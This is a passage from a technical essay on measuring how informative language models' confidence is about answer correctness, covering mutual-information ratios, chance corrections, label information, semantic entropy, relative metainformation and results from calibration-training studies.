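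The formula counts only occupied bins, so the excess can differ between two models that answered the same questions. With 559 questions, the excess is 0.001 bits for a model whose confidences fill two bins and 0.013 bits for one whose confidences fill all 11. If training leads a model to spread its confidences over more bins, the training therefore looks slightly more successful than it was. This hardly matters for GPT-4.1-mini on TriviaQA, where training on trivia raised the ratio from 0.05 to 0.27, but it matters more for small gains, such as the rise from 0.00 to 0.02 on MMLU-PRO after the same training.

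Choosing the bin edges to maximise I(Z;B), as Dayan did for each participant, raises the estimate further because the chosen edges partly fit chance differences. One safeguard is to choose the edges using half of the questions and calculate the information on the other half.

### Shuffling and resampling

Cacioli estimates the excess directly with a permutation null, which shows what ratio to expect when confidence and correctness are unrelated. He keeps the marks and the bins but shuffles which mark goes with which confidence, so any remaining connection is due to chance. He shuffles and recalculates the ratio 2,000 times, then subtracts the average of these ratios from the observed one. Shuffling does not change the overall accuracy, so H(Z) stays the same.

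The shuffled values also provide a test, because chance is a poor explanation for the observed ratio if very few of them are as high. All four of Cacioli's models passed this test on TriviaQA, with p values below 0.001. Dayan also used permutations to correct his estimates.

Subtracting a permutation null does not correct for information lost by merging bins or for errors by the grader. The correction is also only approximate when the confidence is very informative. In a bin where nearly every answer is right, chance distorts the entropy less than it does in the shuffled data, so the subtraction may remove slightly too much.

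The bootstrap estimates how much the ratio would vary across different samples of similar questions. An evaluator with 559 questions draws 559 from them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. After repeating this a thousand or more times, the evaluator takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios as a confidence interval. For the untuned version of Llama 3, Cacioli reports a corrected ratio of 0.300 on TriviaQA, with an interval from 0.282 to 0.322. The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so it would be about three times as wide with 559 questions as with 5,000.

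Steyvers and colleagues use a paired bootstrap with 1,000 draws. For each question in a draw, they include the model's responses from both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty between draws don't widen the interval for the change. This is a sound way to judge whether training made a difference, but their methods describe no correction for the excess.

The bootstrap can't make that correction by itself, and it makes the problem slightly worse. Each draw treats the observed answers as the whole population and adds its own chance differences, so the resampled ratios tend to be higher than the observed ratio, which is already too high. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting a permutation null within each draw. The interval still won't account for the grader's mistakes, or for how much the model's answers would change if it were asked the same questions again.

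### What to report with the value

Someone who wants to reproduce a ratio needs to know:

- the exact version of the model, the temperature and the full prompt;
- for a stated number, the scale and whether the model gave the number before or after its answer;
- for a log-probability, which words it covers and whether the evaluator divided by length;
- for agreement, the number of samples, their temperature and the method of grouping them;
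- who or what graded the answers, and how the evaluator treated refusals;
- the bin edges, how the evaluator chose them, which bin a value on an edge goes into and how many bins were occupied;
- the number of questions, the accuracy and any selection of the questions;
- the method of correcting for chance, and the number of shuffles and bootstrap draws.

Steyvers and colleagues removed many of the questions on which all ten samples agreed, so that their training and test data would cover the whole range of agreement. On TriviaQA, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answers from 0.84 to 0.56. A ratio calculated from the remaining questions therefore doesn't describe how the model would do on TriviaQA as a whole.

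For stated confidence, a table of the number of right and wrong answers at each distinct value is often more useful than the ratio itself. The table is short because models use so few values, and readers can use it to recalculate the ratio with any bins, as well as the AUC and the ECE. For a continuous signal, the equivalent is a file with the confidence and the mark for every answer.

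## What is lost without a fixed set of answers

When a model answers "Yorkshire" to the question about Henry I, a user may want to know whether Yorkshire is right, or which county is right. Confirming that Yorkshire is right answers both questions, but a user who learns that it is wrong still doesn't know where Henry was born. Answer-level information concerns only the first question. Information theory also has a measure for the second, but calculating it requires a fixed list of possible answers.

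### Information about which answer is right

Suppose a model has to name the bird in each of many photographs, and there are only four species to choose from. Let Y be the right species, A the species the model names and B, as before, the confidence bin. Label information is the number of bits that the model's answer and confidence together give about the right species:

label information = I(Y;A,B) = H(Y) − H(Y|A,B)

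H(Y) is the uncertainty before the model's reply, which is 2 bits if the four species are equally common. H(Y|A,B) is the average uncertainty that remains after the reply. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) calls label information "transmitted information" and bases RMI on it.

The chain rule for entropy shows how label information is related to right-or-wrong marks. By this rule, the uncertainty about two things together is the uncertainty about one of them plus whatever uncertainty remains about the other once the first is known. We can apply it to Y and Z in either order:

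H(Y,Z|A,B) = H(Y|A,B) + H(Z|Y,A,B)

H(Y,Z|A,B) = H(Z|A,B) + H(Y|Z,A,B)

H(Z|Y,A,B) is zero, because anyone who knows both the right species and the model's answer knows whether they match. H(Y|A,B) therefore equals the whole right-hand side of the lower equation. When Z is 1, the right species is the one the model named, so no uncertainty about Y remains. Only wrong answers contribute to H(Y|Z,A,B), which gives:

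H(Y|A,B) = H(Z|A,B) + P(Z = 0) × H(Y|A,B,Z = 0)

The uncertainty about which answer is right equals the uncertainty about whether the model's answer is correct plus the uncertainty about the alternatives. This last term is the uncertainty about which other answer is right when the model's answer is wrong, multiplied by how often the model is wrong.

The same split works for a single question. In the earlier example, a model gave Yorkshire a probability of 0.90, Kent 0.06, Hampshire 0.03 and Norfolk 0.01. These probabilities have an entropy of 0.60 bits, of which 0.47 bits is uncertainty about whether Yorkshire is right. If Yorkshire is wrong, the other three counties have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.30 bits. The model gives this case a probability of 0.1, so it adds the remaining 0.13 bits.

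An evaluator who records only right or wrong keeps the uncertainty about correctness and discards the uncertainty about the alternatives.

### Two options and four options

With two options, knowing whether an answer is correct also tells you which option is right, so no information is lost. Meyen and colleagues give an invented example with 400 answers, two equally common options and an accuracy of 70%. The initial uncertainty about the right option is 1 bit, and the answer and confidence together remove 0.26 bits. Knowing only the model's answer and its accuracy would remove 0.12 bits. The other 0.14 bits come from the confidence and are exactly the information it gives about correctness.

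The figure of 0.14 bits comes from treating each combination of answer and confidence separately. In the example, high-confidence answers are right 95% of the time for one option and 86% for the other. Answer-level information pools the two options within each confidence level, which lowers the figure to 0.13 bits. Pooling loses nothing if the accuracy at each confidence level is the same for every option. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2021) worked with that simpler case in *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification*. They showed that, for two equally likely options and calibrated confidence, label information is the average of 1 − H2(confidence), so it depends only on how often each confidence level occurs.

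With four options, the discarded part can be large. Suppose two models each name the bird in 1,000 photographs, 250 each of ravens, carrion crows, herring gulls and common gulls. Both get 640 right, and whichever bird they name, both have the same accuracies and confidences as in the earlier 1,000-question example. The first model confuses ravens only with carrion crows, and herring gulls only with common gulls. When the second model is wrong, the right answer is equally likely to be any of the other three birds.

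| | Errors within a pair | Errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Initial uncertainty about the bird | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Remaining uncertainty about correctness | 0.68 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Remaining uncertainty about the alternatives | 0 bits | 0.57 bits |
| Label information | 1.32 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Answer-level information | 0.26 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Normalised answer-level information | 0.28 | 0.28 |

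The 0.57 bits is the 36% error rate multiplied by log2 3. Answer-level information is the same for both models because they get the same mark and state the same confidence on every question. But if a user learned that an answer was wrong, they could always name the right bird with the first model, and would have to guess among three with the second. With a second guess on each wrong answer, the user would get every bird right with the first model and about 76% right with the second.

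Label information can be substantial even when answer-level information is close to zero. Meyen and colleagues work out which calibrated responses carry the most and the least label information at a given accuracy. For four equally likely options and an accuracy of 40%, the least informative model always gives one option 40% and the others 20% each, which carries 0.08 bits of label information. The most informative model rules out as many options as it can, leaving two equally likely options on 40% of questions and three on the rest, which carries 0.65 bits. But its confidence in the option it names is always 50% or 33%, so its answer-level information is only 0.02 bits, compared with zero for the least informative model. An evaluator who saw only the marks and the confidences would miss nearly all of the difference between the two models.

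### Why the calculation fails for open-ended questions

A free-form question has no agreed list of answers, but the possible uncertainty about the alternatives grows with the length of the list. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this uncertainty to the error rate multiplied by log2(L − 1), where L is the number of options. At an error rate of 36%, the limit is 0.57 bits for four counties and 1.89 bits for England's 39 historic counties. Many questions, such as who said something or why something happened, don't suggest a list, so two evaluators could draw up lists of very different lengths and get different values of label information from the same replies.

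Label information also requires H(Y), which depends on how likely each answer was before the model replied. In a laboratory task, the experimenter sets these probabilities by deciding how often each stimulus appears, but for a trivia question, it isn't clear what the starting probability of an answer such as "Yorkshire" should be.

Counting how often each answer occurs doesn't help. Suppose 1,000 questions have 1,000 different right answers and the model also gives 1,000 different answers. Each of the model's answers occurs with exactly one right answer, so the counts leave no uncertainty about Y, and label information comes out at log2 1,000, or 9.97 bits, even if the model got every question wrong. Wrong answers about the birds help show which species the model tends to confuse, but a wrong answer about Henry I's birthplace shows nothing about the next question.

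The same difficulty affects ordinary multiple-choice exams, where option A is a different answer each time, but there the evaluator can ask the model for a probability for every option. Steyvers and colleagues had only one confidence value per answer, and their open-ended questions had no fixed set of possible answers, so they did not calculate the multiclass version of RMI.

Finally, the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Yorkshire", "the county of York" and "Yorks" would need to share one probability, so somebody has to decide which strings mean the same thing before calculating entropy over answers.

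An evaluator could avoid these problems by rewriting each question with four options, but the result would measure how well the model chooses among those options, which may include a right answer it would never have produced on its own. The result would also depend on the wrong options the evaluator picked, since three implausible ones leave little uncertainty about which option is right.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

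A partial substitute is to let the model produce the list. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. A language model then put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other in the context of the question. In answer to "What is the capital of France?", for example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. The last step is to calculate the entropy over the groups:

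semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) log2 p(g)

Here p(g) is the probability of group g. It can be estimated from the model's token probabilities if they are available, or otherwise as the share of samples in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler estimate performed about as well.

Suppose that, of ten answers about Henry I, six are Yorkshire, two are Kent, one is Hampshire and one is Norfolk. The semantic entropy is 1.57 bits. By the same chain rule, 0.97 bits is uncertainty about whether a sample belongs to the Yorkshire group, and 0.60 bits is uncertainty about which other group it belongs to. The agreement score that Steyvers and colleagues used is 0.6. If the other four answers were all Kent, the semantic entropy would fall to 0.97 bits, but the agreement score would still be 0.6. Semantic entropy therefore captures how the model's answers spread over the alternatives, which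 a single confidence leaves out.

That spread helps predict errors. Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to separate wrong answers from right ones across six open models and five sets of questions. The average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treated every wording as a different answer. An evaluator could also sort semantic entropy into bins and calculate I(Z;B), but the result would again be information about correctness.

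To get from semantic entropy to label information, we would have to assume that each answer's share of the model's samples equals its chance of being right. If six of ten samples said Yorkshire and two said Kent, Yorkshire would need a 60% chance of being right and Kent a 20% chance. This assumption can be far from true even for the most common answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1-mini, before they removed any questions, the agreement scores had an ECE of 0.08 on TriviaQA, but 0.27 on GSM8K and 0.29 on MMLU-PRO. The assumption may be tolerable for trivia, but these figures don't cover the less common answers.

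*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which classifies the successors of semantic entropy, describes a newer method called Self-Assessment that obtains the missing probabilities. The method turns the groups of sampled answers into the options of a multiple-choice question, then reads the probability the model assigns to each option. This produces the kind of distribution that label information needs, but only over answers the model has already produced.

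### Right answers that never appear

Ten samples often miss some of the answers a model could give. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared semantic entropy from small samples with semantic entropy from 100 samples, and found that the small samples gave values that were too low on average. Under a simple assumption about how quickly the frequencies of different meanings fall off, ten samples should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four.

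McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If n samples contain k different meanings, of which f appear once, the estimated total is:

estimated number of meanings = k × n / (n − f)

The Henry I example has four meanings in ten samples, and two of them appear only once, so the estimate is 4 × 10 / 8, or 5. This suggests that the model might name a fifth county, but it doesn't show which one or whether that county is right. The full method combines this formula with a second estimate based on how similar the answers are. It lowered the mean squared error for all five models on all four sets of questions, and by more than half on biomedical questions.

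More sampling won't necessarily find the right answer either. If a model has learned a common misconception, all its samples may agree on the same wrong answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that semantic entropy is then zero. Read as uncertainty about the right answer, zero would mean that the right answer is known, even though it isn't among the samples. Farquhar and colleagues state that they designed their method for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next, not for consistent errors of this kind.

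*Inside-Out* (2025) reports that, for some questions, a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every wrong candidate when the researchers supplied it. If so, even a very large sample of answers can omit one that the model would rank first.

Researchers still disagree about how much information models encode but don't express in their answers. Much of the evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models generate answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. It also found that crude grading of the answers could create a false signal in the probes. The limit on sampling doesn't depend on this dispute, because a right answer that the model never generates is missing from the groups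 of sampled answers even if the model encodes it.

### Grouping errors and cost

The list also depends on how finely the evaluator groups the answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked a language model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The grouping method separated them because the full date entails the year but not the reverse. Semantic entropy was then high enough to flag the answer as unreliable, although all the samples were compatible.

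The same thing could happen with Henry I. If two of the six Yorkshire answers were "Selby, in Yorkshire", a strict rule would put them in a separate group and raise the semantic entropy from 1.57 to 2.12 bits. *Position* (2026), which argues that most methods for measuring uncertainty in language models are forms of clustering, notes more generally that poor grouping can split one belief into several and inflate the uncertainty. McCabe and colleagues note that such splits can raise the estimate while unseen meanings lower it. The two errors don't necessarily cancel.

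People sometimes disagree about grouping too. According to Steyvers and colleagues, the human raters in Farquhar and colleagues' study agreed with one another on 87% of entailment judgements, and GPT-4 agreed with the raters equally often.

Some newer methods replace entailment with distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers this way. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), a threshold sets how different two answers in the same group can be. A low threshold might separate Selby from Yorkshire, and a high one might merge Yorkshire with Lancashire. The number of alternatives therefore depends partly on a setting the evaluator chose. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because answers can be grouped by meaning simply by grouping them by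 letter, as *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) observes.

Questions with several right answers cause a different problem. If ten samples name ten different moons of Jupiter, semantic entropy is as high as it can be for ten samples, although every answer is right. McCabe and colleagues, who included questions with up to 722 acceptable answers, describe semantic entropy and similar measures as indicators of diverse meanings, not of factual error. Label information is also hard to apply to these questions, because the chain-rule split assumes that exactly one answer is right.

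Grouping also adds to the computation needed for repeated sampling. With Farquhar and colleagues' procedure, grouping ten answers that all differ can take 90 entailment judgements per question, two for each of the 45 pairs. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* mentions a method that needs less computation, in which probes estimate the entropy from a model's internal states in one pass. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) aims to reduce computation by grouping tokens instead of whole answers. But a quicker estimate of the entropy doesn't include a list of the alternatives, so it can't show which other answer might be right.

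An evaluator who samples several answers to each question can learn more from them by checking where the right answer ranks. Suppose the most common answer is wrong on 360 of 1,000 questions. The right answer might be the second most common on 150 of those, rank lower on 50 and be absent from the samples on 160. A user who tried the second most common answer when the first was wrong would then correct 150 of the 360 errors. Label information still can't be calculated from these counts, because 160 questions have no list of answers that includes the right one.

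## Accuracy and the choice of normalisation

Evaluators divide I(Z;B) by H(Z) to compare models with different accuracies. This adjusts for the initial uncertainty about correctness, but the ratio still changes with accuracy. In multiple-choice tests, its maximum is also below 1 and depends on the accuracy and the number of options.

### The same confidence at a higher accuracy

Suppose the model in the 1,000-question example gets 900 questions right instead of 640, while right answers and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of stated confidences.

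| Stated confidence | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Accuracy in bin, 640 right | Accuracy in bin, 900 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6% | 44% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.85 | 23% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 14% | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The AUC stays at 0.82, because it compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The ratio falls from 0.28 to 0.23. The same calculation works for any accuracy:

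| Accuracy | H(Z) (bits) | I(Z;B) (bits) | Ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.469 | 0.110 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 0.64 | 0.943 | 0.264 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.469 | 0.109 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

The ratio falls at high accuracy because low confidence multiplies the odds of an error by a fixed factor. A wrong answer is about seven times as likely as a right one to have a confidence of 0.75. If 36% of all answers are wrong, 80% of the answers at 0.75 are wrong. If only 1% of all answers are wrong, about 7% of the answers at 0.75 are wrong. A user who sees a confidence of 0.75 in the second case still expects the answer to be right, so most of the uncertainty about the rare errors remains.

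As accuracy rises from 64% to 90%, I(Z;B) falls by nearly 60% and H(Z) falls by about half. Dividing I(Z;B) by H(Z) therefore removes much, but not all, of the effect of accuracy in this example.

The ratio hardly changes with accuracy when accuracy is near 50%. Cacioli's four models had accuracies between 48% and 63% on TriviaQA, so their entropies of correctness were all between 0.95 and 1.00 bits. He notes that dividing by such similar numbers has almost no effect. His most informative model had nearly twice the ratio of his least informative one. Judging by the example, differences in accuracy alone are too small to produce that gap.

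Measures of human metacognition have the same problem. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed data from 6,912 people and found that no measure then in use was independent of task accuracy. Rahnev's *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compared 17 measures and found that dividing a measure by the value predicted by signal detection theory left only a weak dependence on performance, while subtracting the predicted value worked poorly. The success of division doesn't carry over to H(Z), which is the total uncertainty about correctness rather than the part that a responder of a given ability could be expected to remove.

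### Relative metainformation

Meyen and colleagues propose a different yardstick. They work out the least and the most label information (the bits that an answer and its confidence together give about which option is right) that a responder can have at a given accuracy. Relative metainformation, or RMI, is the responder's position between the two:

RMI = (label information − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

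For two equally likely options and an accuracy a, the limits are:

lowest = 1 − H2(a)

highest = 1 − 2(1 − a)

If one option is more common than the other, the entropy of the options replaces the 1 in both lines. At an accuracy of 70%, the limits are 0.12 and 0.40 bits.

A responder at the lower limit has the same chance of being right on every question, so its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A responder at the upper limit either knows the answer or guesses, and knows which it is doing, like one of the observers that Dayan considers. At an accuracy of 70%, it guesses on 60% of questions, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.60 bits. No responder with the same accuracy can have a lower average uncertainty. This is because the entropy curve is concave, so replacing answers of middling certainty with a mixture of sure answers and pure guesses always lowers the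 average.

In the invented example with 400 answers and an accuracy of 70%, label information is 0.26 bits, so the RMI is (0.26 − 0.12) / (0.40 − 0.12), or 0.50. Dividing answer-level information by H(Z) for the same data gives only 0.16. Meyen and colleagues call division by H(Z) "overly penalizing" in this setting, because no responder could reach a ratio of 1.

These limits assume that the evaluator knows how common each option is, that the responder's confidence equals its true chance of being right, and that the responder chooses the option its evidence makes more likely. Only the last assumption restricts the responder much in practice, because an evaluator can replace each stated confidence with the accuracy observed for that answer and rating, as in the calculation of I(Z;B). RMI is therefore also unaffected by overconfidence and reversed scales, and Meyen and colleagues suggest treating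 it as a measure of the potential for metacognition.

The last assumption means that confidence in the chosen option can't be below 50%. If someone answers "left" and gives it a 10% chance of being correct, Meyen and colleagues recode the response as "right" with 90% confidence. This recoding credits the responder with higher accuracy rather than with unusually informative confidence.

The limits also matter when several responders' answers are combined. Meyen and colleagues call a responder at the upper limit a specialist and one at the lower limit a generalist. Suppose three responders, each 70% accurate, answer the same two-option question, and their answers are combined using their confidences. Three specialists can be wrong only when all of them are guessing, which happens on 21.6% of questions, and the group's answer is then wrong half the time. The group is therefore right on 89% of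 questions, compared with 78% for three generalists. This calculation assumes that confidence is calibrated and that the responders' mistakes are independent, but models trained on similar text may well share mistakes.

Machine-learning researchers also use the limits in the other direction. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) use the information that the remaining pixels of an image carry about its label to set an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy.

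### What RMI leaves in

RMI ranges from 0 to 1 at any accuracy, but the same kind of responder can get a different RMI when the task becomes easier. The next table compares three kinds of responder on a two-option task. The middle one is the ideal observer of signal detection theory.

| Responder | Ratio at 70% accuracy | Ratio at 90% accuracy | RMI at 70% accuracy | RMI at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
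| Same confidence every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal observer | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Knows or guesses | 0.32 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |

The ideal observer uses its evidence perfectly at both accuracies, yet its RMI more than doubles and its ratio rises about fourfold. But in the 1,000-question example, the ratio fell as accuracy rose. Whether the ratio rises or falls with accuracy therefore depends on how the answers and confidences arise, and no general formula can correct for the effect of accuracy without a model of that process.

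Meyen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that readers need to see the accuracy beside the RMI. They also found a purely statistical link between the two in their simulations. When chance made a responder look more accurate than it was, its estimated RMI tended to be too low. *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?*, a later conference abstract by Meyen, Göppert and Franz, claims more plainly that the measure separates accuracy from the quality of confidence, but concedes that such measures are hard to interpret. The ideal observer's results favour the earlier paper's more cautious wording.

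### Why RMI doesn't extend to trivia answers

With more than two options, RMI requires the probability, given each response, that each option is correct. For a trivia question, a single answer and its confidence don't give these probabilities, so Steyvers and colleagues divided by H(Z) instead.

The limits also depend on the list of options. For four equally likely options and an accuracy of 70%, the formulas of Meyen and colleagues give limits of 0.64 and 1.40 bits on label information. Both limits are higher with ten options. A question with no list of options has no such limits, so an evaluator cannot place a value between them.

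### A ceiling for the answer-level ratio

An evaluator can still calculate the maximum ratio of I(Z;B) to H(Z). Meyen and colleagues show that the ratio can't reach 1 with two options. The extension below to any number of options is a new, unpublished derivation. It assumes that the responder picks the option most likely to be right given its evidence, and that it learns nothing more before stating its confidence.

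Suppose there are L equally likely options. The likeliest of them has at least a 1/L chance of being right, so accuracy at every confidence level is at least 1/L. Because the entropy curve is arched, the responder leaves the least uncertainty if it is certain of some answers and purely guesses the rest. Let g be the share of guesses. A guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/L, and all the errors come from guesses, so:

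1 − a = g × (1 − 1/L)

g = (1 − a) × L / (L − 1)

Each guess leaves H2(1/L) bits of uncertainty about correctness, and each certain answer leaves none. The highest possible ratio is therefore:

ceiling = 1 − g × H2(1/L) / H2(a)

With four options and an accuracy of 70%, the responder guesses on 40% of questions. A guess has a 25% chance of being right and leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the average over all questions is 0.32 bits. The initial uncertainty was 0.88 bits, so the fraction of it that can be removed has a ceiling of 0.63.

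| Accuracy | Two options | Four options | Ten options | Chance negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1 |

The ceiling rises with the number of options because guesses become easier to classify as right or wrong. A guess between two options has a 50% chance of being right, so even a responder that knows it is guessing can't tell whether it is correct. If there are thousands of possible answers, the same responder can report that its guess is almost certainly wrong.

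With two options, dividing the ratio by its ceiling gives the RMI, provided that accuracy at each confidence level is the same for both options. In the example with 400 answers, 0.16 / 0.32 is 0.50. With more options, the two measures can rank responders differently. Suppose two responders each have an accuracy of 70% on questions with four options, and each is certain of some answers. On the remaining questions, one always narrows the choice to two options, while the other guesses among all four. The first has the highest label information possible at that accuracy, 1.40 bits compared with 1.20, but its ratio is only 0.32, compared with 0.63. Its guesses are right half the time instead of a quarter of the time, which makes it harder to predict which ones are wrong.

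A responder can exceed the ceiling if it gains evidence after answering. In Dayan's simulation, the rater with the precise extra clue had a ratio of 0.7 at 69% accuracy, where the ceiling is 0.31. A language model that states its confidence after its answer might similarly detect a mistake it can no longer correct. It can also violate the assumption that the responder chooses the most likely option, either because random sampling produced an answer it rates as unlikely or because it learned a common misconception in training. On questions about misconceptions, its accuracy at some confidence level may be well below chance.

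### Two-option tests and free-form tests

Ratios from two-option and free-form tests aren't comparable, even for the same model. Steyvers and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on questions in different formats after it was trained on confidence targets from three sets of questions. The table adds to their results the ceiling for each test at the model's accuracy.

| Test | Options | Accuracy | Ratio | Ceiling |
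|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| MMLU-PRO | Mostly 10 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA | Free-form | 0.48 | 0.30 | About 1 |

The model's confidence seems more informative on TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA, but as a share of the ceiling, the result is higher on TruthfulQA (45%) than on TriviaQA (about 30%). These shares are rough because TruthfulQA tests misconceptions and may not satisfy the assumption behind the ceiling. The result on MMLU-PRO is low by either calculation, so the number of options doesn't explain it.

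The AUC has a ceiling in two-option tests too. Under the same assumptions, the limits that Meyen and colleagues place on the receiver operating characteristic curve imply that the AUC can't exceed 0.79 at 70% accuracy. Even a responder that knows exactly when it is guessing gives its lucky and wrong guesses the same confidence, and the AUC counts each tie between a correct and a wrong answer as half. An AUC of 0.75 is therefore close to the best possible result on a two-option test at this accuracy, but leaves much more room for improvement on a free-form test.

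Free-form questions largely avoid the ceiling, unless their wording leaves only a few plausible answers. When the answer is one of England's 39 historic counties, the ceiling is 0.94 at an accuracy of 70%. A question that asks which of two kings reigned earlier has only two plausible answers, whether or not it lists them as options, so the ceiling is 0.32 again. An evaluator who mixes two-answer questions with ordinary trivia should report the two groups separately.

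Accuracy affects the ratio even when the chance of guessing the right answer is negligible. The 1,000-question example is a free-form case, since its lowest bin has an accuracy of 20%, which the assumptions rule out for a two-option test. Its ratio still fell from 0.28 to 0.23 when accuracy rose.

### Comparing models despite the dependence

One remedy is to compare models at the same accuracy. An evaluator could give the stronger model harder questions, but any difference in the ratio may then come from the questions. The evaluator can instead keep the same questions and calculate I(Z;B) as if half of the answers were right, using the distribution of confidences among right answers and the distribution among wrong answers. In the 1,000-question example, this gives 0.285 bits whether the model got 640 or 900 answers right.

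The adjustment assumes that the spreads among right and wrong answers would stay the same at another accuracy, which may be false if the extra errors came from a different kind of question. It is also unreliable when a model makes few errors, because with ten wrong answers, moving one to another bin changes the spread among wrong answers by ten percentage points. The adjustment doesn't remove the ceiling, so comparing models still requires questions with the same number of options.

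Comparing one model before and after a change is usually safer, because the questions stay the same and accuracy often does too. Steyvers and colleagues trained each model on the answers it already gave most often, so there was little reason to expect its answers to become more accurate. Across the three tests on familiar kinds of question, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by 0.01 (95% interval about 0 to 0.03). Such a small rise can hardly explain the much larger gains in the ratio on those tests. On TruthfulQA, the ratio more than doubled even though accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.78, which lowered the ceiling slightly.

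The design doesn't guarantee a stable accuracy, though. After training on trivia alone, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GsM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.21 to 0.06, while its ratio rose from 0.00 to 0.06. After training on MMLU-PRO alone, its accuracy on the same problems was almost unchanged, at 0.19, and its ratio rose to 0.04. The model's confidence in its mathematics was therefore more informative after the trivia training when measured by the ratio or by AUC (0.63 against 0.61), but less informative when measured in bits (about 0.02 against 0.03). The differences are small on every measure.

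Reporting raw bits would have made that discrepancy visible, but it doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. In the 1,000-question example, the bits fell much more steeply than the ratio did. Raw bits are better suited to estimating how much the confidence helps a user on an average answer. When a model is nearly always right, its confidence can add little, so a low number of bits is correct. Raw bits also avoid division by a small entropy, which magnifies chance error in the ratio. With 1,000 questions and 11 occupied bins, chance adds about 0.007 bits to the estimate. That adds 0.01 to the ratio at an accuracy of 0.19 and 0.02 at an accuracy of 0.06, which is a third of the value that Steyvers and colleagues report after the trivia training.

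## What the measure has shown in language models

Only two studies seem to have published values of I(Z;B) / H(Z) for language models. Steyvers and colleagues calculated the ratio for stated confidence, before and after training two models to state their confidence better. Cacioli calculated it for the token probabilities of four smaller models. The ratio for a whole set of trivia questions did not rise much above 0.3 in either study, so even the most informative confidence removed only about a third of the uncertainty about correctness.

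### Training a model to state its confidence

In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that agreement among ten sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for both GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. They wanted each model to convey the information in that agreement in a single reply.

For each training question, they calculated how often the most common of the ten answers was right across all questions in the same set with the same rate of agreement. That accuracy, plus or minus a random amount of up to 0.05, became the target confidence. In their example from MMLU-PRO, the most common answer was right only 35% of the time when eight of the ten answers agreed, so the model would learn to state a confidence of about 0.35 for such an answer. Because the training used correctness only as an average, a question with ten identical wrong answers had the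 same target as one with ten identical right answers, apart from the random amount.

They trained separate versions of each model on MMLU-PRO, GSM8K and TriviaQA, and another version on all three. They used 2,000 training questions each from the first two sets and 800 from TriviaQA. They tested the models on new questions from these sets and on three sets not used in training: TruthfulQA, 1,373 medical questions from MetaMedQA and 649 legal questions from LegalBench. The table shows the results when the training and test questions came from the same set, with the value before training first.

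| Test | Model | Ratio | AUC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | GPT | 0.05 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.13 → 0.16 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.27 → 0.11 | 0.64 → 0.64 |
| GSM8K | GPT | 0.00 → 0.16 | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.21 → 0.21 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 0.02 → 0.27 | 0.62 → 0.83 | 0.66 → 0.04 | 0.29 → 0.28 |
| MMLU-PRO | GPT | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.33 |
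| MMLU-PRO | Llama | 0.01 → 0.14 | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.38 → 0.45 |

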